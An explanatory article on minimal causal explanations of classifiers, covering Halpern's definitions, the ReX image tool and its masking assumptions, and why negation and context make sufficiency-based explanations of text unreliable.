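# Minimal causal explanations for language models: why negation and context make them harder than for images

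## What is a minimal causal explanation?

A minimal causal explanation of a classifier's output is a set of parts of the input that is enough by itself to produce that output and contains no smaller set that is also enough. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "ladybug" for a photograph or "positive" for a film review. The idea of minimal causal explanations comes from the theory of actual causality, which deals with what caused a particular event, and researchers have developed it mostly for images. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found that less than 1% of the pixels in one photograph of a ladybug were enough for the label "ladybug" when the rest were blanked out.

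A short excerpt from a text can easily express the opposite of the whole. For example, an invented review might read, "The trailer promised a brilliant, moving film; the two hours behind it are a chore." The review is a complaint, but the words "a brilliant, moving film" are praise when read alone. Images are less prone to this problem, since a patch cut from a photograph of a ladybug does not usually reverse the meaning of the picture.

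The systems that read such reviews are now mostly language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It serves as a classifier when someone asks it for a label and compares the probabilities of the possible answers. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that these models are too large and complex for a precise causal account of any particular output to be practical. Minimal explanations are more modest and need only black-box access, which means the investigator submits inputs and reads outputs without looking inside the model. To learn which parts of an input matter, the investigator masks some of them, either by deleting them or by replacing them with a fixed filler value called the baseline, and runs the model again. The baseline can be a black pixel for an image, or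 a special filler token that some models met in training for a text.

### Variables, equations and interventions

The definition used here comes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. He and Judea Pearl published an early version in *Causes and Explanations*, and Halpern later revised it. It starts from a causal model, which describes a situation using variables and structural equations that give the value of one variable in terms of others. Some variables get their values from outside the model. A context is one complete setting of these outside variables, and given a context, the equations determine the values of all the other variables.

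In *Mathematical Explanations*, Halpern (2024) uses a forest fire as his example. The variable L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 otherwise, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. In a dry forest, either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, so the equation is FF = max(L, MD). In a wet forest, the fire needs both, so the equation is FF = min(L, MD). The context includes the weather and the arsonist's state of mind, which together determine L and MD.

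An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and discards the equation that normally determines it. For example, [MD ← 0] takes the match away from the arsonist, whatever he intended, and leaves the lightning unchanged. If the lightning and the match were both present, this intervention prevents the fire in the wet forest, where FF = min(1, 0) = 0, but not in the dry forest, where FF = max(1, 0) = 1.

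Lawyers use a similar test, called the but-for test, in which A is a cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. In the wet forest, the match and the lightning each pass. In the dry forest, neither passes alone, and only the pair counts as the cause. The but-for test also gives a wrong answer when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, but most people call her throw the cause. Halpern's definition of an actual cause gets this right by holding some true facts fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, then removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle whole. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) shorten the definition to one line: A is a cause of B if,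 conditional on some fact C that actually holds, A is a but-for cause of B. A cause must also be minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary parts.

### Halpern's definition of explanation

Whether something explains an event depends on what the person asking already knows. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors gave the example of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer. His years in asbestos manufacturing explain the illness to a stranger, but not to someone who already knew about them. Halpern represents this knowledge by a context set K, which contains the contexts the person considers possible. Sufficiency has to hold in every context in K.

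Here X = x denotes a collection of variables with their values, and φ denotes the event to be explained. The assignment X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if four conditions hold.

1. Setting X to x by intervention makes φ true in every context in K. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for all u in K, where the sign ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the model M and context u.
2. In every context in K where X = x and φ both hold, at least one member of X = x belongs to an actual cause of φ, possibly together with facts outside X.
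3. No strict subset of X satisfies the first two conditions.
4. K contains at least one context where X = x and φ both hold.

The first condition is sufficiency, which Halpern treats as the key one. If K holds all four combinations of lightning and match, then in the dry forest the lightning alone is an explanation of the fire, and so is the match alone. In the wet forest, the explanation must include both. But if the person asking about the wet forest already knows that lightning struck, K shrinks to the contexts with lightning in them, and the match alone becomes the explanation. (Halpern calls it a trivial one, since anybody who sees the fire can infer the match.) The forest and its equation are the same in both wet-forest cases, so the explanation changes only because K does.

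Causes and explanations can therefore differ in size. When lightning and a match are both present in the dry forest, the actual cause is the pair, but either one alone is an explanation. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) makes the same point with an election in which three people may vote and one vote is enough to win. A's vote explains the victory because it secures the result whatever the others do. This holds even when C also voted and the actual cause is the two votes together. An earlier adaptation of the definition by Mothilal and colleagues required some part of the explanation to be an actual cause on its own, which made all three votes together the only explanation. Chockler and Halpern reject this as unintuitive, which seems right. That requirement would also rule out separate explanations of an image label, though a cat's ears and nose may be one good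 explanation of the label "cat" and its tail and hind paws another.

Sufficiency in every context is a strict requirement, so Chockler and Halpern allow partial explanations, whose conditions need to hold only with some stated probability.

### The single-context definition

In the causal model of a classifier, the parts of the input are variables, the output is one more variable O, and every arrow runs from an input to the output. Chockler and Halpern prove that in such a model, when K contains every combination of input values, the second of the four conditions follows from sufficiency. If fixing X guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, then the smallest change to the whole input that alters the output must change part of X, so X contains part of an actual cause. That leaves sufficiency and minimality to check.

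The proof assumes that no input influences another. Chockler and Halpern make this assumption for simplicity and say it is generally false for images, since pixels that form a cat's ear should have an eye below them. Chockler and colleagues later defended it as accurate, because covering one pixel doesn't change the others and the ear and eye are only correlated in the data. The later view seems right for masking, and it applies to text in the same limited sense. Masking a word doesn't change the other words, but the assumption doesn't cover how the model combines them.

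For images, Chockler and colleagues simplify further. Give each pixel a mask variable, which is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if the baseline replaces it. Let O be 1 if the classifier's label is the same as for the intact image, and 0 otherwise. Let u₀ be the context in which everything is masked. A set V of mask variables is then a single-context explanation if

- (M, u₀) ⊨ [V = 1](O = 1), which means that restoring the pixels in V to the fully masked image restores the original label, and
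- no strict subset of V does the same.

If the blank image already gets the original label, the explanation is the empty set. Otherwise, Chockler and colleagues prove that V meets this definition exactly when the masking of V is an actual cause of the label's absence from the blank image. They prefer one context to many because they judge that sets that must work regardless of the other pixels give less intuitive results on images. Their tool, ReX, searches for approximate single-context explanations.

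### Where the two definitions disagree

A toy program with three yes-or-no features is enough to show how the definitions differ. The program checks entries in a guest list and accepts an entry if it contains a name and any brackets come as a pair. The features are the name, the opening bracket and the closing bracket, and masking a feature means deleting it. For the entry "(Anna)", there are eight ways to keep or delete the features, and the program accepts only two of the results, "(Anna)" and "Anna".

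With everything deleted, the program rejects the blank entry. Restoring the name gives "Anna", which it accepts, so the name alone is the single-context explanation. Suppose K instead holds all eight combinations. Where the opening bracket is present but the closing one is missing, restoring the name gives "(Anna", which the program rejects. Adding the opening bracket to the set does not help, because the result is still "(Anna" wherever the closing bracket is missing. Adding the closing bracket instead gives "Anna)" wherever the opening bracket is missing, which the program also rejects. Only the full set of three features is sufficient in every context.

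| Contexts considered | Explanation of "accepted" |
|---|---|
| The blank entry only (single-context definition) | The name |
| All eight combinations | The name and both brackets |
| The four combinations with the opening bracket in place | The name and the closing bracket |

The trouble arises because sufficiency in this program is not monotone. Sufficiency is monotone when adding more of the original input to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. In the guest list, "Anna" is sufficient on its own but no longer sufficient once one of its original brackets is added. When sufficiency is monotone and K consists of partial maskings of the original, the two definitions pick out the same sets.

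Real image classifiers have the same possible defect. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) took a set of pixels sufficient for the label "ladybug" and added at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph. The label changed to "adolescent newt", although the classifier labels the whole photograph "ladybug".

Researchers set different requirements for the hidden parts. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three types of sufficiency. Under baseline sufficiency, the output must stay the same when the hidden parts take one fixed filler value. Under probabilistic sufficiency, it must stay the same with high probability when they vary at random. Under robust sufficiency, it must stay the same for every value in a stated range. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values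 of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) uses the baseline approach even for logical formulas, setting the other variables to "neutral" values. Choosing K is even harder for text, because it requires deciding which other sentences count as alternatives.

### Necessary sets and smallest sets

A set of input parts is sufficient if it restores the output when everything else is removed. A set is necessary if removing or changing it alters the output while the rest of the input stays in place. Kelly and Chockler write the masking version of necessity as (M, u₁) ⊨ [V = 0](O = 0), where u₁ is the context with nothing masked.

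Deleting the opening bracket from "(Anna)" makes the program reject what is left, so the opening bracket is a necessary set. It is not part of the sufficient set, which was the name. Kelly and Chockler prove that when sufficiency is monotone, every sufficient set shares at least one member with every necessary set. Without monotonicity this is not guaranteed, and someone who saw only the single-context explanation of "(Anna)" would not know that the brackets mattered.

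The converse case, a set that is sufficient but not necessary, is more common. Suppose a vault opens with either the manager's key or two clerks' keys together, and all three people have turned their keys. The manager's key is sufficient but not necessary, because the clerks' keys would keep the vault open without it.

The vault example also shows that a minimal set need not be the smallest. The manager's key is a minimal sufficient set, and so is the pair of clerks' keys, because neither clerk's key works alone. Only the manager's key is the smallest sufficient set. Some papers use "minimal" for both ideas. Bassan and colleagues, for instance, describe minimal sufficient reasons as the smallest subsets, and elsewhere use the more exact phrase "cardinally minimal".

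Both kinds of set are hard to find. A sentence of 20 tokens has 2²⁰ subsets, a little over a million, and each further token doubles the number. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is a single-context explanation is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input. The hard part is checking that the set is minimal, since checking that it is sufficient takes a single run of the model. For a standard class of neural networks, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a smallest baseline-sufficient set is NP-complete, and that even approximating its size is intractable in the worst case. Practical tools therefore return sets that are sufficient and fairly small, but not necessarily minimal.

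### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model used, and plausible if it makes sense to people. There is some reason to consider a minimal sufficient set faithful, because sufficiency is tested on the model itself. But the set can omit other inputs the model used, just as the manager's key is sufficient to open the vault even when the clerks' keys are opening it at the same time. Masked inputs can also be unlike anything in the model's training data, and Bassan and colleagues warn that this can lead to wrong conclusions about which sets are sufficient.

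A minimal causal explanation does not have to seem plausible to people. Chockler and colleagues say that a good explanation should show what information a model uses even where people find it unintuitive, which is common with language models. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 study of how models handle formal causal problems, removed single tokens from the questions. Removing some tokens made accuracy collapse completely, and large changes often came from tokens that a person wouldn't need to solve the problem. Leaving those tokens out of an explanation would make it less faithful to the model, even though it would look more sensible.

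Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this problem. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning is not a faithful account of its computation, even though it can read as a series of logical steps towards the answer and producing it plays an important part in reaching that answer. Researchers can check such accounts from outside the model. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) describes a test by Atanasova and colleagues that inserts text into the input; if the prediction changes, the model's new explanation should mention the inserted text. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that larger models were consistently more faithful on its metrics. It also found that differences between instruction-tuned explanations and ones imitating human examples often reflected how much the explanations said.

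## Why does the idea work for images?

The idea works for images mainly because the evidence for a label tends to lie close together in the picture, and a patch cut from a picture usually still shows the same thing. A program can therefore start with large blocks, discard those that contribute nothing, and examine the rest more closely. ReX, which Chockler and colleagues built, works this way and takes about six seconds per image to return a set of pixels that restores the label.

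### How ReX finds a small sufficient set

ReX ranks the pixels by responsibility and picks from the top. A pixel's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if no such set contains it. For example, a pixel that is sufficient by itself scores 1, and one that needs three other pixels scores 1/4. Computing exact scores for single pixels would take far too long, so ReX approximates them in seven steps.

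1. It cuts the image into four rectangles at random positions.
2. It masks the rectangles in every combination and asks the classifier for a label each time. There are 15 ways to leave at least one rectangle visible. One of these is the whole image, which already has a label, so this step takes 14 runs.
3. It gives each rectangle a responsibility. If the top left rectangle restores the label alone, it scores 1. If the label needs both left rectangles, each scores 1/2.
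4. It cuts the responsible rectangles into four again and repeats the test. When the label needs two rectangles together, ReX keeps one intact while it cuts up the other, and then swaps them.
5. It stops cutting when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four score the same. It then divides each rectangle's score equally among its pixels.
6. It repeats all of this from 20 random starting cuts and averages the scores.
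7. It takes the fully masked image and restores pixels in order of score until the original label returns.

(The scores in step 3 follow the paper's definition and worked example. Its pseudocode counts masked rectangles instead, which can give different scores.)

The averaging matters because the first cut may split the decisive object four ways if it is in the middle of the picture. All four rectangles then score the same, and that start gives ReX no useful information. Another random cut will probably leave more of the object in one piece.

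Chockler and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. After one round, the map of responsibility was crude. Further rounds produced two peaks, one on each side of the person, and after 100 rounds the strongest was around the rear tyre. The rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus", but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

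The final set is always sufficient, because the last step tests it on the classifier. But it may not be minimal, because a pixel that ReX restored early can become unnecessary after it restores others.

### Why ReX settles for an approximation

The number of times ReX runs the classifier grows no faster than 2^s nN, where s is the number of rectangles in each cut, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of starting cuts. Since s is always 4 and N is 20 by default, the number of runs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels. An exhaustive search would have to consider 2ⁿ sets of pixels. For a common input size of 224 × 224 pixels, n is 50,176 and 2ⁿ has more than 15,000 digits.

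If sufficiency were monotone, meaning that adding pixels to a sufficient set never made it insufficient, one could prove a sufficient set minimal by showing that removing any single pixel loses the label. Real classifiers don't guarantee monotonicity. Removing any one pixel may lose the label while removing fifty restores it, so a proof of minimality has to rule out all the smaller sets.

This check makes the problem co-NP-complete. In their proof, Chockler and colleagues turn any logical formula into a small causal model in which the full set of inputs is a minimal sufficient set exactly when no assignment of truth values makes the formula true. A fast test for minimality would therefore also be a fast test for unsatisfiability, and nobody has found one. They also prove that computing exact responsibility scores is intractable.

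### How small the sets are

The researchers tested ReX on three classifiers. Two, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Large, are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. The third is a vision transformer, or ViT, which cuts the picture into square patches and compares them with one another. The test images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and from two collections in which people had outlined the main objects. A fourth collection, "Photobombing", contained ImageNet photographs with black patches added where they did not change the label.

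The comparison covered eight other tools, including LIME, which masks parts of a picture in many ways and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. Most of the tools score every pixel but do not select a set of pixels. The researchers therefore applied the last step of ReX to each tool's scores, restoring pixels in order of score until the label returned.

| Classifier | Average set size on ImageNet, ReX | Average set size on ImageNet, LIME | Share of set outside added patches, ReX | Share of set outside added patches, LIME |
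|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.3% of image | 6.5% of image | 97% | 89% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 2.9% of image | 4.9% of image | 97% | 89% |
| ViT | 16.9% of image | 22.5% of image | 96% | 89% |

ReX produced the smallest sets on average for all three classifiers. The paper's summary gives an average size of 3–5% of the image, but that figure holds only for the two convolutional networks.

Even a random set of pixels would fall mostly outside a small patch, so the figures for the added patches need a baseline. Another tool, KernelSHAP, provides a rough one. Its sets for ResNet50 covered about two thirds of each image, so they could hardly have excluded the patches selectively, but 92% of their area still lay outside them. LIME's 89% is therefore probably no better than chance. ReX's 97% is better, but by less than it first appears.

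The comparison with human outlines was mixed. For ResNet50, 64% of the average ReX set lay inside the outlined object in one collection, compared with 30% for LIME. In the other collection, LIME was slightly ahead, with 65% to ReX's 62%. In both collections, more than a third of the average ReX set was background.

Another measure restores pixels in order of score and averages the classifier's confidence along the way, as a fraction of its confidence for the whole picture. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, ReX averaged 1.11, which means the classifier was often more confident about partly restored photographs than complete ones. Pictures evidently contain pixels that count against their own label. This causes ReX little trouble, because it needs only one set of pixels that produces the label and can leave the opposing pixels masked.

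### What the method assumes about pictures

ReX does not check separately for an actual cause, and the justification is the theorem by Chockler and Halpern that sufficiency already implies one. The theorem has five conditions:

- the inputs are causally independent, which means that, in every context, setting some of them by intervention leaves all the others unchanged;
- every combination of input values occurs in some context;
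- the inputs include everything that directly affects the output;
- some combination of input values would change the output;
- the proposed explanation consists of some of these inputs.

An example from the same paper shows what goes wrong without independence. Let A copy the value of B, and let C be 1 if A or B is 1. Suppose all three are 1. Setting A to 1 guarantees that C is 1, so A is sufficient. But if A is set to 0, C stays 1 because B is still 1. Setting B to 0 makes both A and C 0. B is therefore an actual cause of C by itself, while A is not part of any actual cause, even though it is sufficient.

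Chockler and Halpern also describe two coupled pixels where turning on the first turns off the second, a connection that the existing tools would miss. Chockler and colleagues defend independence for images by pointing to the Photobombing pictures, which are still valid photographs with a patch on them. They concede that this defence may not cover models that claim to learn causes as well as correlations. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) add that independence fails for tables and spectra. In a table of patients, for instance, changing the date of birth should also change the age. The ReX documentation nevertheless lists tables and spectra among its input types, along with colour images, 3D scans and audio, but not text.

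The search also assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible rectangles. If the decisive pixels were scattered singly among useless ones, the search might discard them early. Chockler and colleagues accept that this could happen, especially with images altered to fool a classifier, but say they have not seen it in practice. Such cases are plausibly rare, since neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. However, their experience is weak evidence of this, because a search that discards scattered sets early will seldom find one.

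Masking also works best when the label names something present in the picture. A label such as "no tumour" gives the search nothing to locate. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues consider sufficient sets less informative for such labels (*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, 2026).

### Is a masked image still a fair test?

Nearly all the images that ReX gives a classifier are mostly blank, and few classifiers were trained on anything like them. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by blacking out square patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 began to predict labels that fit the pattern of black squares, such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of its labels were unrelated to the original image. LIME explanations of this network also depended on the filler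 colour, and those made with eight different colours agreed with one another hardly more than random ones would.

This result and the ReX result, where a ResNet50 kept its label with about 97% of the picture masked, can both be true. Jain and colleagues measured what happens to masked images in general, whereas ReX searches for the unusual ones that keep the label. Together, the results raise the worry that some of the sets ReX finds work only because of the filler.

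*Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025), which comes from the ReX group itself, provides direct evidence for this worry. The researchers computed sufficient sets for a photograph of a platypus, using several filler values. The classifier labelled every resulting image "platypus", but none of the sets contained any part of the animal. The researchers also found that no single filler value was best across models and datasets.

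One reply is to remove parts of the picture without filling the gaps. A vision transformer allows this because it takes a collection of patches and can run with some missing. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer usually gave the same label even with large parts of the picture removed this way. They also retrained a ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out, which reduced the problem. But retraining produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain the original one.

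Chanchal and colleagues offer a method for convolutional networks, which cannot skip patches. It sets the network's internal values for the masked region to zero at several layers, so the filler has little influence on the result. They tested the resulting sets by pasting them onto 100 plain backgrounds and counting how often the network kept the same label. On average, their sets did 30–40% better than those from other methods. When they pasted the sets onto photographs of other things, the label stayed the same only about 20% of the time at their strictest confidence setting, so even these sets are sufficient mainly against plain backgrounds. The method also has to change the network's internals, so it doesn't work with only black-box access.

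Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, still use a filler, but make it from the picture itself. They replace the hidden areas with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy, then adjust the mask to show as little of the original as possible while keeping the output steady. This avoids large blank areas, but the blurred copy still contains the rough layout of the scene, so a set of pixels that is sufficient with this filler might not be sufficient with a blank one. The result depends on the filler here too, so an explanation is incomplete unless the filler is specified.

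### Several explanations for one picture

A picture usually has more than one minimal sufficient set, so reporting only one may seem arbitrary. Chockler and colleagues built a second tool, MultEX, to find several sets that share no pixels. It uses the same responsibility scores but searches from many starting points. It found at least two such sets for 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs classified by a ResNet50, and most often found three. When each set also had to keep at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence, the share of photographs with at least two sets fell to 48%.

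The extra sets can reveal mistakes. The ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sufficient sets overlapped with the racket, but a third was part of the player's shorts, and the classifier was slightly more confident in the label when given the shorts (0.25) than when given either piece of racket (about 0.23). Someone who saw only one of the first two sets would have concluded that the model was working properly.

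However, no tool can guarantee a complete list, because a picture can have too many minimal sufficient sets. Suppose a classifier accepts any picture in which at least half the pixels are green. If a picture is entirely green, every selection of half its pixels is a minimal sufficient set. A picture with 4 pixels has 6 such sets, and one with 20 pixels has 184,756. Chockler and colleagues prove that this example is the worst possible case. By default, MultEX looks for up to ten sets, which was enough in practice because few of the photographs had more than six.

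When a picture contains the evidence for its label several times over, several sets will work. This is a reason to report more than one, but it doesn't count against the definition. It also makes the search easier, because ReX has more chances to find a set that works.

### Sets that people cannot recognise

In the documentation for ReX, the explanation for a photograph of a ladybird covers 0.04% of the image, or about 20 pixels, which is too little for anyone to identify an insect. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) had already found the same problem on a larger scale in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier finds strong evidence in regions that contain nothing meaningful to a person.

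Their method starts with the full image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss reduces the classifier's confidence least. They applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and kept only the last 5% of the pixels in each picture. A network called ResNet20 classified 92.5% of these remnants correctly, the same as for the full photographs. Four people shown similar remnants classified 19% correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and people score about 94% on full photographs.

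For ImageNet, the researchers used a faster version of the method, and the sufficient pixels were often near the edges of the picture, away from the object. The set for a pizza was mostly the plate's outline and the table, and the set for a traffic light was sky. So other search methods find sets that are scattered or far from the object, and ReX may return tidier patches partly because it searches in rectangles.

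Carter and colleagues argue that these pixels contain real patterns and are not a quirk of one network. They trained new networks on only the 5% of pixels kept from each image. On unseen images reduced in the same way, these networks did almost as well as normal networks do on whole images. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of pixels got only about half the answers right. One weakness of this evidence is that a network that could see the whole test image chose which pixels to keep, so the positions of those pixels may reveal its answer.

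Such a set can still be faithful, which makes it useful for checking a model for faults. It is less helpful to someone who wants to understand a single decision, because they can learn little from 20 unrecognisable pixels except that the model is strange. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) use ReX to compare models in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. They doubt that such small sets would help people and mostly avoid calling them explanations.

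### Different models need different pixels

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake ran ReX with the same settings on 15 classifiers of five types, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average set ranged from 5% of the image for a ConvNeXt model to 25% for an Inception model, an older convolutional design. The sets also lay in different places. On an overlap scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets), the best models of the five types scored between 0.14 and 0.30 when compared in pairs.

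A minimal set describes one model's response to a photograph, not the photograph itself. This is not a flaw if the aim is to explain the model. The differences between models are unlikely to come only from the blank filler, because Trędowicz and colleagues used blurred and distorted filler and also found that different types of network often relied on different regions.

The meaning of a small set is less clear. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the large models with very small sets may be overfitting, or learning peculiarities of their training pictures. They also say that the size of a set seems to indicate how well a model handles masked images, which fits the results at least as well. The models with the smallest sets were right about 89% of the time, against 80–84% for the Inception models. But high accuracy can't rule out overfitting to ImageNet as a whole, because a shortcut that works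 throughout a collection also works on its test pictures.

Researchers disagree about how the size of a set relates to errors. Kelly and colleagues found that wrongly classified photographs had larger sets, by about 2.6% of the image, and propose using size as an extra check on a model's answers. Carter and colleagues found that wrongly classified pictures in CIFAR-10 had smaller sets. The two groups used different pictures and different tests. Carter and colleagues required each set to reach a fixed level of confidence, while ReX required only that the label come first. Anyone who wanted to use size as a warning sign would have to find out whether larger or smaller sets indicate errors for the particular model, filler and test of sufficiency.

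## How can one negation break a minimal explanation of a text?

Covering a single "no" can reverse the meaning of a paragraph, whereas a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone covers the background. Chen (2024) draws this contrast in *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy*, after interviewing Hana Chockler, whose team wants to extend ReX to language models. Chen concludes that minimal causal explanations are hard to apply directly to them. The argument is in Chen's words, and Chen quotes Chockler as saying, "We are not there yet".

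If covering a "no" changes the label, the investigator learns that the "no" mattered and can add it to the explanation. The harder case is when the label stays the same, because the investigator can't tell from the test that the remaining words have changed their meaning.

### A four-word review

A toy program labels the invented review "not bad, just dreadful" by adding up word scores. It scores "bad" as −1 and "dreadful" as −2, but a visible "not" changes the score of "bad" to +1. All other words score zero. The label is "negative" if the total is below zero, "positive" if it is above zero and "neutral" if it is zero. The full review scores 1 − 2 = −1, so its label is "negative".

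Let n, b and d be 1 when "not", "bad" and "dreadful", respectively, are visible, and 0 when a filler replaces the word. The total is −b − 2d + 2nb. The last term represents the negation, which has an effect only when "not" and "bad" are both visible. The word "just" never affects the total, so there are eight cases to check.

| Visible words | Total | Label | Sufficient for "negative"? |
|---|---|---|---|
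| none | 0 | neutral | no |
| not | 0 | neutral | no |
| bad | −1 | negative | yes, and minimal |
| dreadful | −2 | negative | yes, and minimal |
| not, bad | +1 | positive | no |
| not, dreadful | −2 | negative | yes |
| bad, dreadful | −3 | negative | yes |
| not, bad, dreadful | −1 | negative | yes |

The two minimal sufficient sets are "bad" and "dreadful". Each has one member, so both words have a responsibility of 1. "Not" has a responsibility of 0, because every sufficient set that contains it also contains "dreadful", which is sufficient on its own.

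"Dreadful" is a good explanation of the label, but "bad" is not. In the full review, "bad" raises the total, since masking it lowers the total from −1 to −2. The definition therefore gives the highest possible responsibility to a word that works against the label. The responsibility score of 0 for "not" is easier to defend, since "not" also works against the label. But "just" gets the same score even though it has no effect on the total, whereas masking "not" moves the total by two points, as much as masking "dreadful".

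Halpern's definition of an actual cause gives a better answer for the full review. Masking "dreadful" changes the label to "positive", so "dreadful" is a but-for cause. "Bad" isn't part of any cause, because the label stays "negative" whenever "dreadful" is visible, whichever other words are masked. The single-context definition accepts "bad" only because it starts from a blank text, where no "not" reverses it.

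Halpern's definition of an explanation also gives the right answer for this review if the context set K contains all eight cases. "Bad" fails because it doesn't produce "negative" when "not" is visible and "dreadful" is masked. "Dreadful" produces "negative" in every case. So the negation breaks the simplified definition that Chockler and colleagues preferred for images, but for this program it doesn't break Halpern's original definition.

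### When does a negation do harm?

The definition handles the review "not bad" correctly on its own. Together the two words score +1, so the label is "positive". "Not" alone is neutral and "bad" alone is negative, so the only minimal sufficient set is the pair, and each word has a responsibility of 1/2. The definition also works for the review "good, not dull". If "good" scores +1 and "dull" scores −1 unless "not" reverses it, the minimal sufficient sets for "positive" are "good" and "not dull", and both are fair explanations.

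A negation can break a minimal explanation when the negated phrase counts against the label but its main word alone counts for it. This often happens in reviews that concede a point before giving a verdict. In "The plot isn't good, but the acting is wonderful", the word "good" may be enough for the label "positive", although the reviewer used it to criticize the plot.

Negation is only one way to produce this failure. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple program that scores the taste of a beer by attaching each word of praise or blame to the nearest mention of taste, smell or appearance. For the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", one minimal sufficient set is "Tastes" with the first "amazing". Another is "Tastes" with the second "amazing", even though that word describes the smell in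 the full review. When the filler hides "smell", taste is the nearest aspect still visible, so the program attaches the praise to it.

In both examples, masking removes a word that determined how to read another word. Camburu and colleagues argue that problems found in such simple programs are likely to persist in neural networks, which sometimes rely on simple combinations of features. The failure is therefore plausible in real models, but we can't tell from a toy program how common it is.

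### Sufficiency is not monotone

Restoring the review's words in the order "bad", "not", "dreadful" changes the label from negative to positive and back to negative. "Bad" alone is sufficient for the negative label, adding "not" makes the set insufficient, and adding "dreadful" makes it sufficient again. The same thing happened in the guest-list program with a stray bracket and in the ladybug classifier with 20 extra pixels, but in text a word as common as "not" is enough.

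Allowing some exceptions does not restore monotonicity. Suppose each word outside the chosen set is independently visible with probability one half, and a set counts as sufficient if the label is "negative" at least 75% of the time.

| Words kept visible | Chance of "negative" |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| bad | 3/4 |
| not, bad | 1/2 |
| not, bad, dreadful | 1 |

"Bad" just reaches the threshold, so this looser definition also accepts it as an explanation. Adding "not" then lowers the chance to 1/2.

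*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that this chance is not monotone in general when the aim is to explain a single input, and that this increases the computing time needed. For a decision tree, which classifies an input by applying a series of simple tests, a fast method can find a minimal set that is sufficient in every case, but finding a minimal set that is sufficient with a given probability is NP-hard.

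They also prove that monotonicity holds when the chance is averaged over all inputs. Seeing more words can't make the label harder to predict on average, although it can for a particular review. The average helps identify which parts of the input a model relies on in general, but it doesn't help explain why the model called this review negative.

### Scoring words one at a time

Some tools score each word separately and leave the reader to work out how the words combine. A common score is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain among players. For text, a word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added to the words already visible, taken over every order in which the words could be added.

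In "not bad, just dreadful", restoring "bad" before "not" lowers the total by 1, and restoring it after "not" raises the total by 1. Each happens in half of the orders, so the Shapley value of "bad" is 0. "Not" gets +1 and "dreadful" gets −2. This ranking is better than the responsibility scores in one respect, because "bad" doesn't appear as a reason for the complaint. But "bad" looks as irrelevant as "just", even though restoring it always changes the total.

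In the review "not bad", the word "not" has a Shapley value of +1 and "bad" has a value of 0, as if "not" were praise by itself. The praise comes from the two words together, which separate scores for each word cannot express.

Camburu and colleagues show the same weakness without a negation. Their program scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", 0.7 if it contains "nice" but not "very good", and 0.6 if it contains only "good". The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9, and its minimal sufficient set is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are about 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very", so "nice" ranks above "very" even though the rule that produced the score doesn't involve it. A search that restored words in this order would return all three, although "nice" is unnecessary.

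Minimal sets do better than Shapley values here, and Camburu and colleagues suggest using both. Together, they would show that "very good" determined the score and that "nice" would have mattered without it.

A simple phrase is unfavourable if it contains "not" or its adjective is unfavourable, but not both. "Bad" and "not good" each meet one condition, while "good" meets neither and "not bad" meets both. Logicians call this "exclusive or", or XOR. It is hard to capture with separate scores because making either condition true can push the answer in either direction, depending on the other condition.

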